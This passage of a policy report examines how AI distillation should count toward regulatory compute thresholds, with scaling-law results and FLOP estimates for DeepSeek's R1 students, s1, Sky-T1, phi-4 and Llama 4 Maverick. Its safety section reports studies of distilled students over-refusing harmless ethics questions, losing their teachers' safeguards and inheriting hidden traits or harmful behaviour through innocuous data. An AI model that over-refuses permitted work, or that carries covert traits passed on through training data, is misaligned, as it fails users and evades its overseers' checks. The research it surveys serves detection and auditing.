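To separate the effects of size and data, they varied one side at a time. In one set of runs they took six teachers, with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, and used each to train students of many sizes under fixed compute budgets. In another they kept four students fixed and varied the size and training data of the teachers. They also paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and trained those students for different lengths of time. The resulting formula, fitted to 697 runs, predicts a student's loss to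 within about 1 percent:

S = T + T^(−c₀) · [1 + (T / (d₁·U))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁·f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

S is the student's loss, T is the teacher's, and U is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are fitted constants.

The formula takes the teacher's loss and adds a gap for what the student fails to copy. The last factor shrinks the gap for students that are larger or train for longer. The two factors before it widen the gap as the teacher gets better. Because the gap is always positive, the formula never predicts that a student will outperform its teacher, although in some runs a student larger than its teacher did.

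The published constants give the results below for a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. With ordinary training, the same student would reach a loss of about 2.37.

| Teacher's loss | Gap | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.06 | 2.36 |
| 2.0 | 0.28 | 2.28 |
| 1.7 | 0.55 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.29 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since their teachers would be better than any in the study, but they show the pattern clearly. Improving the teacher helps the student less and less, and eventually makes the student worse.

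### Equal teachers with unequal compute

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss, so neither appears in the formula. This is a problem for any rule that counts the teacher's FLOP, because developers can reach the same loss with very different amounts of compute. By the study's law for ordinary training, a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters and 155 billion training tokens would have the same loss as one with 3 billion parameters and roughly 920 billion tokens, but the smaller teacher would take more than twice as much compute to train. Full inheritance would therefore add more than twice as much to its students' compute counts, although the formula predicts that the students would be equally good.

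A teacher's loss may not be enough to predict its student's ability either. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers and distilled each into a student with 1.7 billion parameters. When training relied heavily on the teacher's probabilities, the teacher's loss predicted how well the student handled text like its training data. It was a poor predictor of how well the student handled other kinds of text and of its scores on 15 benchmarks.

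The largest teacher, with 8 billion parameters, raised the student's average benchmark score by 4.3 percent over ordinary training when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8 percent when it had trained on 300 billion. The longer training increased the teacher's compute tenfold, from about 1.4 × 10^21 to 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. These are small differences on noisy benchmarks, but they count against a rule that treats more teacher compute as a sign of a more capable student.

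### The capacity gap

Beyond some point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the **capacity gap**. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that a very capable teacher learns patterns its student cannot represent, at the expense of simpler ones the student could have learned. They prove that this happens in a much simpler kind of model and reproduce it in small neural networks.

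The full sum of teacher and student compute keeps rising with the teacher's compute even when the extra compute makes the student worse. Taking the larger of the two counts has the same flaw once the teacher's is larger. A regulator could not easily correct for this, because the point at which more teacher compute starts to hurt depends on the student as well as the teacher. In one set of Apple's runs, a 198-million-parameter student did better with every teacher than it would have with ordinary training, but a 1.82-billion-parameter student did so only with teachers trained on 10^21 FLOP, the largest of the four teacher budgets.

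The gap does not always appear. *ForkLeft* (2026) describes distilling ordinary language models into diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of one at a time. A student with 4 billion parameters gained an average of 2.9 percentage points from a teacher of the same size and 4.9 points from one with 30 billion, with no sign of levelling off.

### How much ordinary training a teacher is worth

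In the Apple study, ordinary training always matches or beats distillation when it has enough data or compute. A teacher can speed up a student's learning, but it cannot change what a network of that size is able to represent. The full compute of a huge teacher is therefore a poor guide to what a phone-sized student can do. The teacher's contribution also fades as the student's own training gets longer, but full inheritance would still add the same amount of compute for the teacher.

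The study's two laws, one for distillation and one for ordinary training, together give a rough estimate of how much extra training compute, in FLOP, would match a teacher's help. The teacher with 7.75 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.0, so with this teacher the student in the table would reach a loss of about 2.28. To reach that loss without a teacher, the student would need nearly 60 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

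| Way of counting | FLOP | Multiple of the student's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Own-training rule | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 |
| Ordinary training that gives the same loss | about 3.5 × 10^20 | about 3 |
| Teacher-inference rule | 4.3 × 10^20 | 3.6 |
| Full-inheritance rule | 7.6 × 10^21 | 64 |

If the predicted loss is off by 1 percent, the true multiple could be anywhere from about two to four. Even so, the own-training rule counts too little compute for this student, and the full-inheritance rule counts far too much. The teacher-inference rule comes close, but partly by luck, because a larger teacher with the same loss would need more compute to process the same tokens and would produce the same student.

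Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. When Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's training in the budget, ordinary training with the same total compute always did at least as well. Full inheritance, which adds all of the teacher's training compute to the student's, therefore gives an upper limit. Measured by loss, no student does better than a model of the same size trained ordinarily with that total. Someone who wants a threshold that never misses a capable student can defend full inheritance on this basis, but it will also cover many weak ones.

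If only the teacher's inference compute counts, and not its training compute, distillation beats ordinary training up to a limit that rises with the student's size. A rule that counts compute this way can therefore still understate the ability of a student with a well-chosen teacher. The formula does not depend on how many students a teacher has, which is another argument against dividing the teacher's compute among them.

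### What the Apple study leaves out

The largest Apple model had 12.6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the 400-billion-parameter teacher in the worked example. Apple trained all the models on one collection of English web pages, which was poorly suited to teaching reasoning. Most scored close to chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The loss tracked scores on simpler English tests, but it does not directly show whether a student could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

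The students also received more of their teachers' output than many do in practice. According to Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, developers usually keep only the teacher's most likely tokens, often between 10 and 128, from vocabularies of more than 100,000. When Busbridge and colleagues kept 128, the student's loss rose by 0.11, about as much as the student's gain from the teacher in the conversion above. Mixing in some ordinary training removed nearly all of that increase. How a developer stores the teacher's output can therefore matter as much as the teacher, without changing any of the FLOP counts.

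Finally, the study covers only students trained on the teacher's probabilities for existing text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the study's scaling law does not cover methods in which the student writes text and the teacher corrects it, because the student's training material changes as it learns. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students trained on text the teacher has written, but they did not test this.

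### From copied style to copied reasoning

An early study of training on a teacher's written answers found that little of the teacher's ability reached the student. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong.

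Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one benchmark, and a student trained on them came close to ChatGPT's score on that benchmark. Moving to a larger base model helped far more than training on more conversations. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied dataset or a stronger base model.

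That conclusion reflects the models and training methods of 2023. Developers now have much stronger base models, and they train them on reasoning traces, in which the teacher works through a problem step by step before answering. The student can then imitate the teacher's method as well as its answer, and developers can discard traces that end in a wrong answer. Most of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were reasoning traces.

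Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, studied what such traces add. They distinguished accuracy, the chance that a model solves a problem on one attempt, from capability, which they measured by whether the model solves it at least once in many attempts. A model can become more accurate by getting more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, whereas greater capability means that it can solve new ones.

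One study compared a small maths model from the Qwen family with two students built on it. One student was DeepSeek's R1 model. The researchers trained the other on correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Both students became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's gained capability, solving 70 percent of the problems in a 2025 maths competition when given 256 attempts at each, against 57 percent for the base model. The other student's advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. Of 18 problems that the base model had rarely solved, this student could no longer solve seven, compared with two for DeepSeek's.

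Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens what a student can do only when the traces contain knowledge the student lacked. Their experiment does not fully establish this, because DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and far more data than their own student, which had at most 30,000 solutions. The result does show that two students with the same base model and capable teachers can gain very different things, and that the teachers' training compute does not explain the difference.

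Training on a teacher's reasoning traces can also make a student worse. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran earlier experiments and compared each student's scores before and after distillation, which the earlier work had not done. In most cases the student got worse at maths, probably because recent models already reason well and fine-tuning them on another model's solutions disturbs what they know. Full inheritance would still add the teacher's entire training compute to each of these weakened students.

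The researchers then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and this time distillation usually helped. Some tasks showed signs of a capacity gap, but where two teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more correct examples. The teacher's ability therefore matters here largely through the data it produces, and a developer can improve that data in other ways, such as by generating more attempts and discarding the failures.

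### Hazardous abilities and safeguards

Regulators worry less about a student's average score than about whether it can help someone cause serious harm and whether it will refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that distillation can copy a model's core abilities, including strong coding skills that are useful in cyberattacks, but little of its safety training. This is plausible, but the brief reports no experiment, and the Forum's members have a commercial interest in discouraging others from copying their models.

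None of the studies above measures how much hazardous ability a student acquires. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would depend on the training examples. A student trained only on maths might learn to plan better without learning any virology, while one trained on a teacher's biology answers could learn new facts. Gudibande and colleagues' success with narrow imitation is concerning because someone who wants a dangerous student needs it to be good at only one thing.

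Two more papers suggest that safeguards can be lost in distillation. In *DART* (2026), a student learned to reason about when people from different groups should be treated differently, but did not learn the limits that kept its teacher's answers safe. The paper's tentative explanation is that a student picks up what its teacher spells out but not what the teacher merely avoids. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that whether one of DeepSeek's R1 students refused a request depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, while the decision developed more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Distillation may explain the difference, since the student learned to imitate deliberation rather than learning its purpose through trial and error, but the two models differ in many other ways.

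A distilled student can be too cautious in one area and less careful in another, which a single test of refusals would miss. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled reasoning models refused 32 percent of harmless questions about ethics, against 0.5 percent for ordinary chat models, and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often on neutral prompts.

Developers can pass on safe behaviour if they set out to. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so that it refused almost everything, then used it to train students in a targeted way. The students learned safer behaviour without refusing harmless requests as the teacher did. The student's safety also depends on the choice of teacher, but not in a way that FLOP would reveal. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that some larger and more capable teachers produced less safe students than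 smaller ones did.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Students can also pick up traits that nobody can see in their training data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. The researchers told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then chose cats much more often when asked to name its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found that it largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

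A likely reason is that two copies of one model represent ideas in the same way internally. A slight bias in the teacher's choice of numbers then pushes the student's weights in the direction that produced the bias, whereas the same push has a different effect in an unrelated model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from zero before training.

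The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. It was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they updated all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given to the model at the start of a chat. In one case, a student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in 13 percent without the prompt. Cloud and colleagues' results with OpenAI's models are harder to interpret because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

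Ordinary language carries a teacher's traits further than numbers do. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of the name from its output. After training on 100,000 examples, a student from Google's Gemma family ranked GPT first among its possible identities. The paper warns developers not to rely on switching model families as a safeguard. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour passed from teachers to students through harmless data. The transfer was strongest when a model from the teacher's own family wrote the data, but it was still substantial when another model did.

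### What a lineage record could add

These findings strengthen the case for using lineage to choose which students to test, even where adding the teacher's compute would be wrong. Unlike a compute count, lineage also helps testers decide what to look for first. If they know that a teacher is biased or has been tampered with, they can look for the same problem in its students. If the teacher reliably refuses dangerous requests, they should check whether the student still does, because the student's developer may have assumed that it does.

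Knowing which model was the teacher can also help auditors examine the data. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a search for hidden biases in text written by models. The words that reveal a bias differ between teachers, so the search works best when the auditor can compare the suspect text with clean text from the same model. An auditor who does not know which model wrote the data cannot easily tell a planted bias from that model's normal style.

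A useful record would include the teacher's name and the base models of both teacher and student, since a shared base makes hidden transfer more likely. It would also show whether the student learned from probabilities, ordinary text or reasoning traces. It should probably list any model that graded the student's answers, too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass through a judge's scores alone, though much more weakly when the judge and the student come from different model families.

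The case for requiring such records is still only moderate. Much of the work on hidden traits uses small models and artificial preferences, and some of the effects disappear when the training method changes. Hidden transfer is most likely when a company builds a student from the same base model as its teacher, and in that case the company has the records of both models.

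## Reasoning models distilled in 2025, counted under each rule

The developers of several small reasoning models released in 2025 disclosed enough about training to calculate each model's total under the three counting rules. Most of them fine-tuned an existing base model on a teacher's worked solutions, whereas the student in the worked example started from random parameters. When a student starts from a base model, that model's pre-training counts under every rule, which makes a large difference to the totals.

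### How much compute R1 took

DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the pre-trained version of its V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then spent 119,000 chip-hours training the model to handle long texts, compared with 2.66 million for pre-training. If both stages were equally efficient, the total for V3-Base is about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

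The reinforcement learning that turned V3-Base into a reasoning model is harder to count. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that the main phase took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gave the same figure as about 20 percent of V3's pre-training compute, and the essay Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff also used one-fifth.

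That figure is almost certainly too high. DeepSeek had not said how many answers the model generated per training step, so Epoch AI used the numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and flagged this as its largest source of uncertainty. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 32 questions with 16 answers each, which is 128 times fewer answers per step.

The hardware records support a lower estimate. DeepSeek reports 147,000 chip-hours for all of R1's training after V3-Base, about 5 percent of V3's total. Chips do fewer useful operations per hour in reinforcement learning because they spend much of the time generating text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes the chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed. On that assumption, R1's extra training took between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP,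 or roughly 1 to 3 percent of V3's pre-training. A reasonable total for R1 is therefore 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The training that made R1 worth copying accounts for only a small fraction of its compute, which is a problem for full inheritance. R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The ordinary V3 chat model scored 39.2 percent, yet a student that learned from it would inherit nearly the same number of operations as one that learned from R1.

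### Counting DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek's distillation dataset contains 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. About half the samples are mathematics and a quarter are code. With three passes over the data, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which works out to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter base model. Distillation added less than 0.1% to that. The largest student started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP if Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That agrees with Epoch AI's remark that Llama 3 70B and its successors took about twice as much compute as V3.

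The teacher's inference also took little compute. Generating the samples that DeepSeek kept took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP by the short formula. The European Commission's guidelines count discarded samples too. DeepSeek had the model write several answers per problem and discarded those that were wrong, mixed languages or were hard to read, but it doesn't say how many. It does report that creating its fine-tuning datasets took 5,000 chip-hours, which sets an upper limit. At 5 to 20 percent of peak speed, that is between 9 × 10^20 and 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Even at full 16-bit speed throughout, the chips could not have exceeded 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, half a percent of the 32-billion-parameter student's total.

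For these students, the own-training and teacher-inference rules give practically the same result. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, comes closest to an exception. The teacher's inference took at least seven times as much compute as fine-tuning that student, but only about 2 percent as much as pre-training its base. The teacher's inference dominated in the worked example because the teacher processed all of the trillion training tokens, far more than the few hundred thousand saved answers used here contain.

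Full inheritance adds R1's 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to each student's total. The 32-billion-parameter student rises to 7.0 × 10^24 and the Llama student to 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent, so the Llama student's true figure could easily exceed the threshold.

### Teachers behind the teacher

The lineage goes back further than R1, where those totals stop. About 600,000 of the samples came from an intermediate version that had been through only the first main stage of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used the same samples to train R1 itself, so the finished R1 was not, strictly speaking, the teacher. The other 200,000 or so cover tasks such as writing and factual questions, and DeepSeek took part of them from V3's fine-tuning data. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, had written the answers to questions of this kind for V3, and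 human annotators had checked them.

V2.5 is therefore probably another teacher of all six students. The Llama student would cross 10^25 FLOP with another 2 × 10^23. V2.5 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so its training would have passed that amount after about 1.6 trillion tokens, a small fraction of what developers were training on in 2024.

A similar problem arises with the 32-billion-parameter student's base model, Qwen2.5. Alibaba used two earlier models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematics version of it, to write some of Qwen2.5's pre-training data. Qwen2 trained on 7 trillion tokens, so the 72-billion-parameter model took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that brings the student's total to 10.0 × 10^24, almost exactly the threshold, not counting the extra training of the mathematics version.

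If a legislature chose full inheritance, the status of both students would depend on how many generations of teachers it counted. More accurate measurement would not do much to settle their status.

The teacher-inference rule is less sensitive to these older models. Alibaba doesn't disclose how much of Qwen2.5's data was synthetic, but even if the 72-billion-parameter model had written all 18 trillion tokens, its inference would have taken 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the student's total to only 6.1 × 10^24. The total could be higher if Alibaba discarded much of the text the model generated. It could also rise if it included the compute Alibaba used to score and sort the pre-training text with older Qwen2 models, which the Commission's general rule would probably count.

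### What the students gained

DeepSeek gives no scores for the untouched base models, but it ran a more telling comparison. It took the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base and trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning instead, for more than 10,000 steps and without a teacher's solutions. These are the results it reported:

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
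|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The own-training rule gives the models in the first two columns almost the same count, about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because training the base model took far more compute than everything that came afterwards. If the answers in the reinforcement-learning run averaged 4,000 tokens, that run took about twice as much compute as the distillation, so the weaker model would have a very slightly higher count. Full inheritance at least gives the better model a higher count, but doubling the count for this gain in performance is arbitrary.

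The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek fine-tuned V2.5 once on ordinary short solutions and once on solutions derived from R1. The version trained on R1's solutions scored 83.2 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74.6 percent for the other version, and 37.4 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 31.1 percent. Its mathematics answers were also about twice as long. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra computation at every query, which none of the three rules counts.

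Ability transferred unevenly to the smallest student. It scored 28.9 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, compared with 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25 percent, it scored 33.8, compared with 49.9 for GPT-4o and 65.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Full inheritance gives this model 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the own-training count of the 32-billion-parameter student, which beats it on every test. A regulator who looked only at the mathematics scores might consider that count reasonable.

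Among the largest students, more parameters also didn't bring better scores overall. The Llama student has over twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen student, and nearly twice the compute under the own-training rule. It scored slightly lower on AIME 2024, slightly higher on GPQA Diamond and about the same on LiveCodeBench.

These scores all date from early 2025, and small models soon passed them. In August 2025 Alibaba reported that a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters scored 81 percent on AIME 2025, where R1 had scored 75 percent. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, so the small model's own training compute is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's higher threshold.

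### A thousand samples or eight hundred thousand

In early 2025 a Stanford-led team made s1-32B by fine-tuning the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions from a Gemini reasoning model. The team reported that the score on AIME 2024 rose from 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when they forced the model to reason for longer.

Fine-tuning on so little text took well under 10^20 FLOP. The team had Gemini solve about 59,000 problems before choosing the best 1,000, but this inference adds little to the count. It would come to about 10^21 FLOP if the solutions averaged 10,000 tokens and Gemini used a trillion parameters per token, both generous assumptions. Under both the own-training and teacher-inference rules, s1 counts as 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as DeepSeek's student of that size.

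Nobody outside Google can work out the student's total under full inheritance, because Google has not published Gemini's training compute. The student would cross 10^25 FLOP if training its teacher took more than 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 10^26 if it took more than about 9.7 × 10^25. The student would inherit the same amount if it had been trained on 800,000 solutions from the same Gemini model instead of 1,000.

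Sky-T1-32B, which a Berkeley group released in January 2025, shares a pre-training run with its teacher, so adding the two models' compute counts that run twice. The group fine-tuned the same Qwen chat model on about 17,000 solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba had built on Qwen2.5, and reported a rise from 17 to 43 percent on AIME 2024. A simple sum gives 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, of which 3.5 × 10^24 is the repeated run. Counting the run once gives the student 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP plus whatever compute Alibaba used for QwQ's reasoning training, which it has not disclosed.

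The two teams reported different AIME starting scores for the same base model, 27 and 17 percent. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is three problems. The improvements are too large to dismiss as noise, but a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

OpenThoughts, another open project, published 114,000 examples written with R1 and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its 32-billion-parameter model has the same counts as DeepSeek's, to two significant figures. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data would remove R1's inference from the total because anyone can download the examples, but that inference added almost nothing to it.

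### The loop between V3 and R1

V3 and R1 each helped to train the other. After DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base, an internal R1-series model generated reasoning data for training specialist models in areas such as code and mathematics. Those specialists generated the final reasoning samples for V3's fine-tuning. When DeepSeek trained the public R1 from V3-Base, V3 rewrote some of the early training examples, judged whether answers were correct, and compared pairs of answers to provide training data for a reward model.

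Suppose a regulator applies full inheritance by adding the total for each teacher to the total for its student. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* does not say what the internal R1 model was built on, but assume it was V3-Base:

- V3's total is V3-Base at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP plus the internal R1 at 3.5 × 10^24, or 6.9 × 10^24.
- The public R1's total is its own 3.5 × 10^24 plus V3's 6.9 × 10^24, or 10.4 × 10^24.

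V3's total includes one pre-training run twice, and R1's includes it three times. This repetition alone puts R1 over 10^25, although DeepSeek's chips performed only about a third of the operations counted. The error would also be included in the totals for R1's students, and the Llama student's total would be 16.7 × 10^24.

Counting each run once brings V3 and R1 each back to about 3.5 × 10^24. A regulator could not make that correction from the totals alone, because 6.9 × 10^24 could come from two large runs or from one run counted twice. The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by excluding the training of parent models.

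Casper and colleagues criticise V3's budget for omitting R1's training. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, against $5.58 million for V3, so including it would raise V3's budget by about 5 percent. The true omission may be larger, because V3's teacher was an earlier, internal version of R1 whose costs are unpublished, and neither figure includes failed experiments. The loophole was still small here because teacher and student shared a base model, but it is much larger when the teacher had its own large pre-training run.

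### Two cases where the teacher did more of the work

Microsoft's phi-4 learned from an unusually large amount of synthetic text, about 400 billion tokens, though it is not a reasoning model of the R1 kind. It has 14 billion parameters and trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats, so its own training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that inference by its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, adds a quarter to that, which brings the count under the teacher-inference rule to about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

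That difference is noticeable, unlike the fraction of a percent for DeepSeek's larger students, but it has no legal effect. Microsoft would have needed more than forty times as much teacher inference to bring phi-4 to 10^25 FLOP, even though Epoch AI already describes it as a relatively extreme case.

Meta's Llama 4 family, released in April 2025, comes much closer to the threshold. Its smaller models were distilled from Behemoth, a far larger model that Meta announced but did not release. Maverick, the mid-sized model, uses 17 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, so its own training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

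Maverick learned from Behemoth's probabilities during pre-training, so Behemoth had to process trillions of tokens rather than a few billion. Running Behemoth over all 22 trillion tokens would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold even without counting Maverick's own training compute.

It is harder to say whether those operations count. Meta used a method it calls codistillation, which took Behemoth's probabilities from forward passes that Meta was already running to train Behemoth. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for text that was new to Maverick's dataset. Most of these passes trained Behemoth, which favors the Commission's exemption, but they also improved Maverick, which favors the general rule. Maverick's count stays close to 2.2 × 10^24 under the exemption but rises to as much as 1.5 × 10^25 under the general rule, enough for the law to presume systemic risk.

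The exemption is probably the stronger argument because it specifically names parent models. It would also let a company count less compute by scheduling the same work differently. A developer that finished training its teacher and then ran it over the student's data would have to count every pass.

### Results at 10^25 and 10^26

The table's counts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's higher threshold is 10 and the American one is 100. The full-inheritance column goes back one generation and counts a shared training run once. The figures for the two smallest Qwen students are slightly low because they leave out the extra training in the mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 that those students started from. Where two AIME scores appear, the first is the base model's.

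| Student | Base: parameters, tokens | Distilled material | Own-training | Teacher-inference | Full-inheritance | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion, 18 trillion | 804,745 samples | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion, 18 trillion | 804,745 samples | 0.76 | 0.76 | 4.3 | 55.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 804,745 samples | 0.72 | 0.72 | 4.2 | 50.4 |
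| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion, 18 trillion | 804,745 samples | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 69.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion, 18 trillion | 804,745 samples | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 72.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion, 15 trillion | 804,745 samples | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 70.0 |
| s1-32B | 32 billion, 18 trillion | 1,000 samples | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 + unpublished | 27 → 57 |
| Sky-T1-32B | 32 billion, 18 trillion | 17,000 samples | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 + unpublished | 17 → 43 |
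| phi-4 | 14 billion, 10 trillion | 400 billion tokens | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.05 + unpublished | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion active, 22 trillion | Probabilities for most tokens | 2.2 | 2.2 to 15 | 54 | – |

At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the own-training rule covers none of these models. The teacher-inference rule, the EU's compromise, wouldn't cover the reasoning students either, so it wouldn't help a legislature worried about cheap copies of a reasoning model. It can matter for students that learn from a large teacher throughout pre-training, but whether they are covered depends on how shared passes are counted, which the guidelines don't address.

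Full inheritance certainly covers Maverick. Whether it covers DeepSeek's two largest students depends on how far back the count goes, and it gives no usable result for s1, Sky-T1 or phi-4 without figures from another company. It also doesn't distinguish the students that gained most. For DeepSeek's models, it adds the same 3.5 to every row, whether the student scored 29 percent on AIME or 73 percent.

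All of the models exceed the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP regardless of how distillation is counted, because even the smallest base model is above it. The European Commission calculates about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed example with the size and token count of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

That does not necessarily give DeepSeek any duties for its students. Under the final guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For its larger students, DeepSeek's fine-tuning took less than 0.1% of the original's training compute. Alibaba and Meta would keep whatever duties they had for the original models.

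At a threshold of 10^26, none of the students with a known total is a frontier model under any of the rules. Maverick comes closest, at a little over half the threshold when all of Behemoth's training is included. Behemoth would also fall below the threshold on these figures, so California's law would place no duties on Meta because of it, and the usual answer that the teacher's owner is already covered would not apply. Under full inheritance, only s1, Sky-T1 and phi-4 could still reach the threshold, and Sky-T1 would need an implausible amount of undisclosed reasoning training to do so.

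New York's abandoned clause would not have covered DeepSeek's students. R1's training compute was far below 10^26 FLOP, so the model would not have qualified as the frontier teacher the clause required. The cost of the distillations would also have fallen far below the clause's $5 million minimum. At $2 per chip-hour and 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, fine-tuning even the Llama student would have cost between about $9,000 and $20,000.

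## Teachers owned by someone else

The full-inheritance totals for s1, Sky-T1 and phi-4 are incomplete because another organisation trained each model's teacher and had not published all of its compute. Applying the rule requires knowing that distillation took place and how much compute went into the teacher. A company that distils its own model knows both, and a regulator can order it to report them. When someone else owns the teacher, one company may know about the distillation and another about the compute, and sometimes nobody knows both.

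### Who knows what

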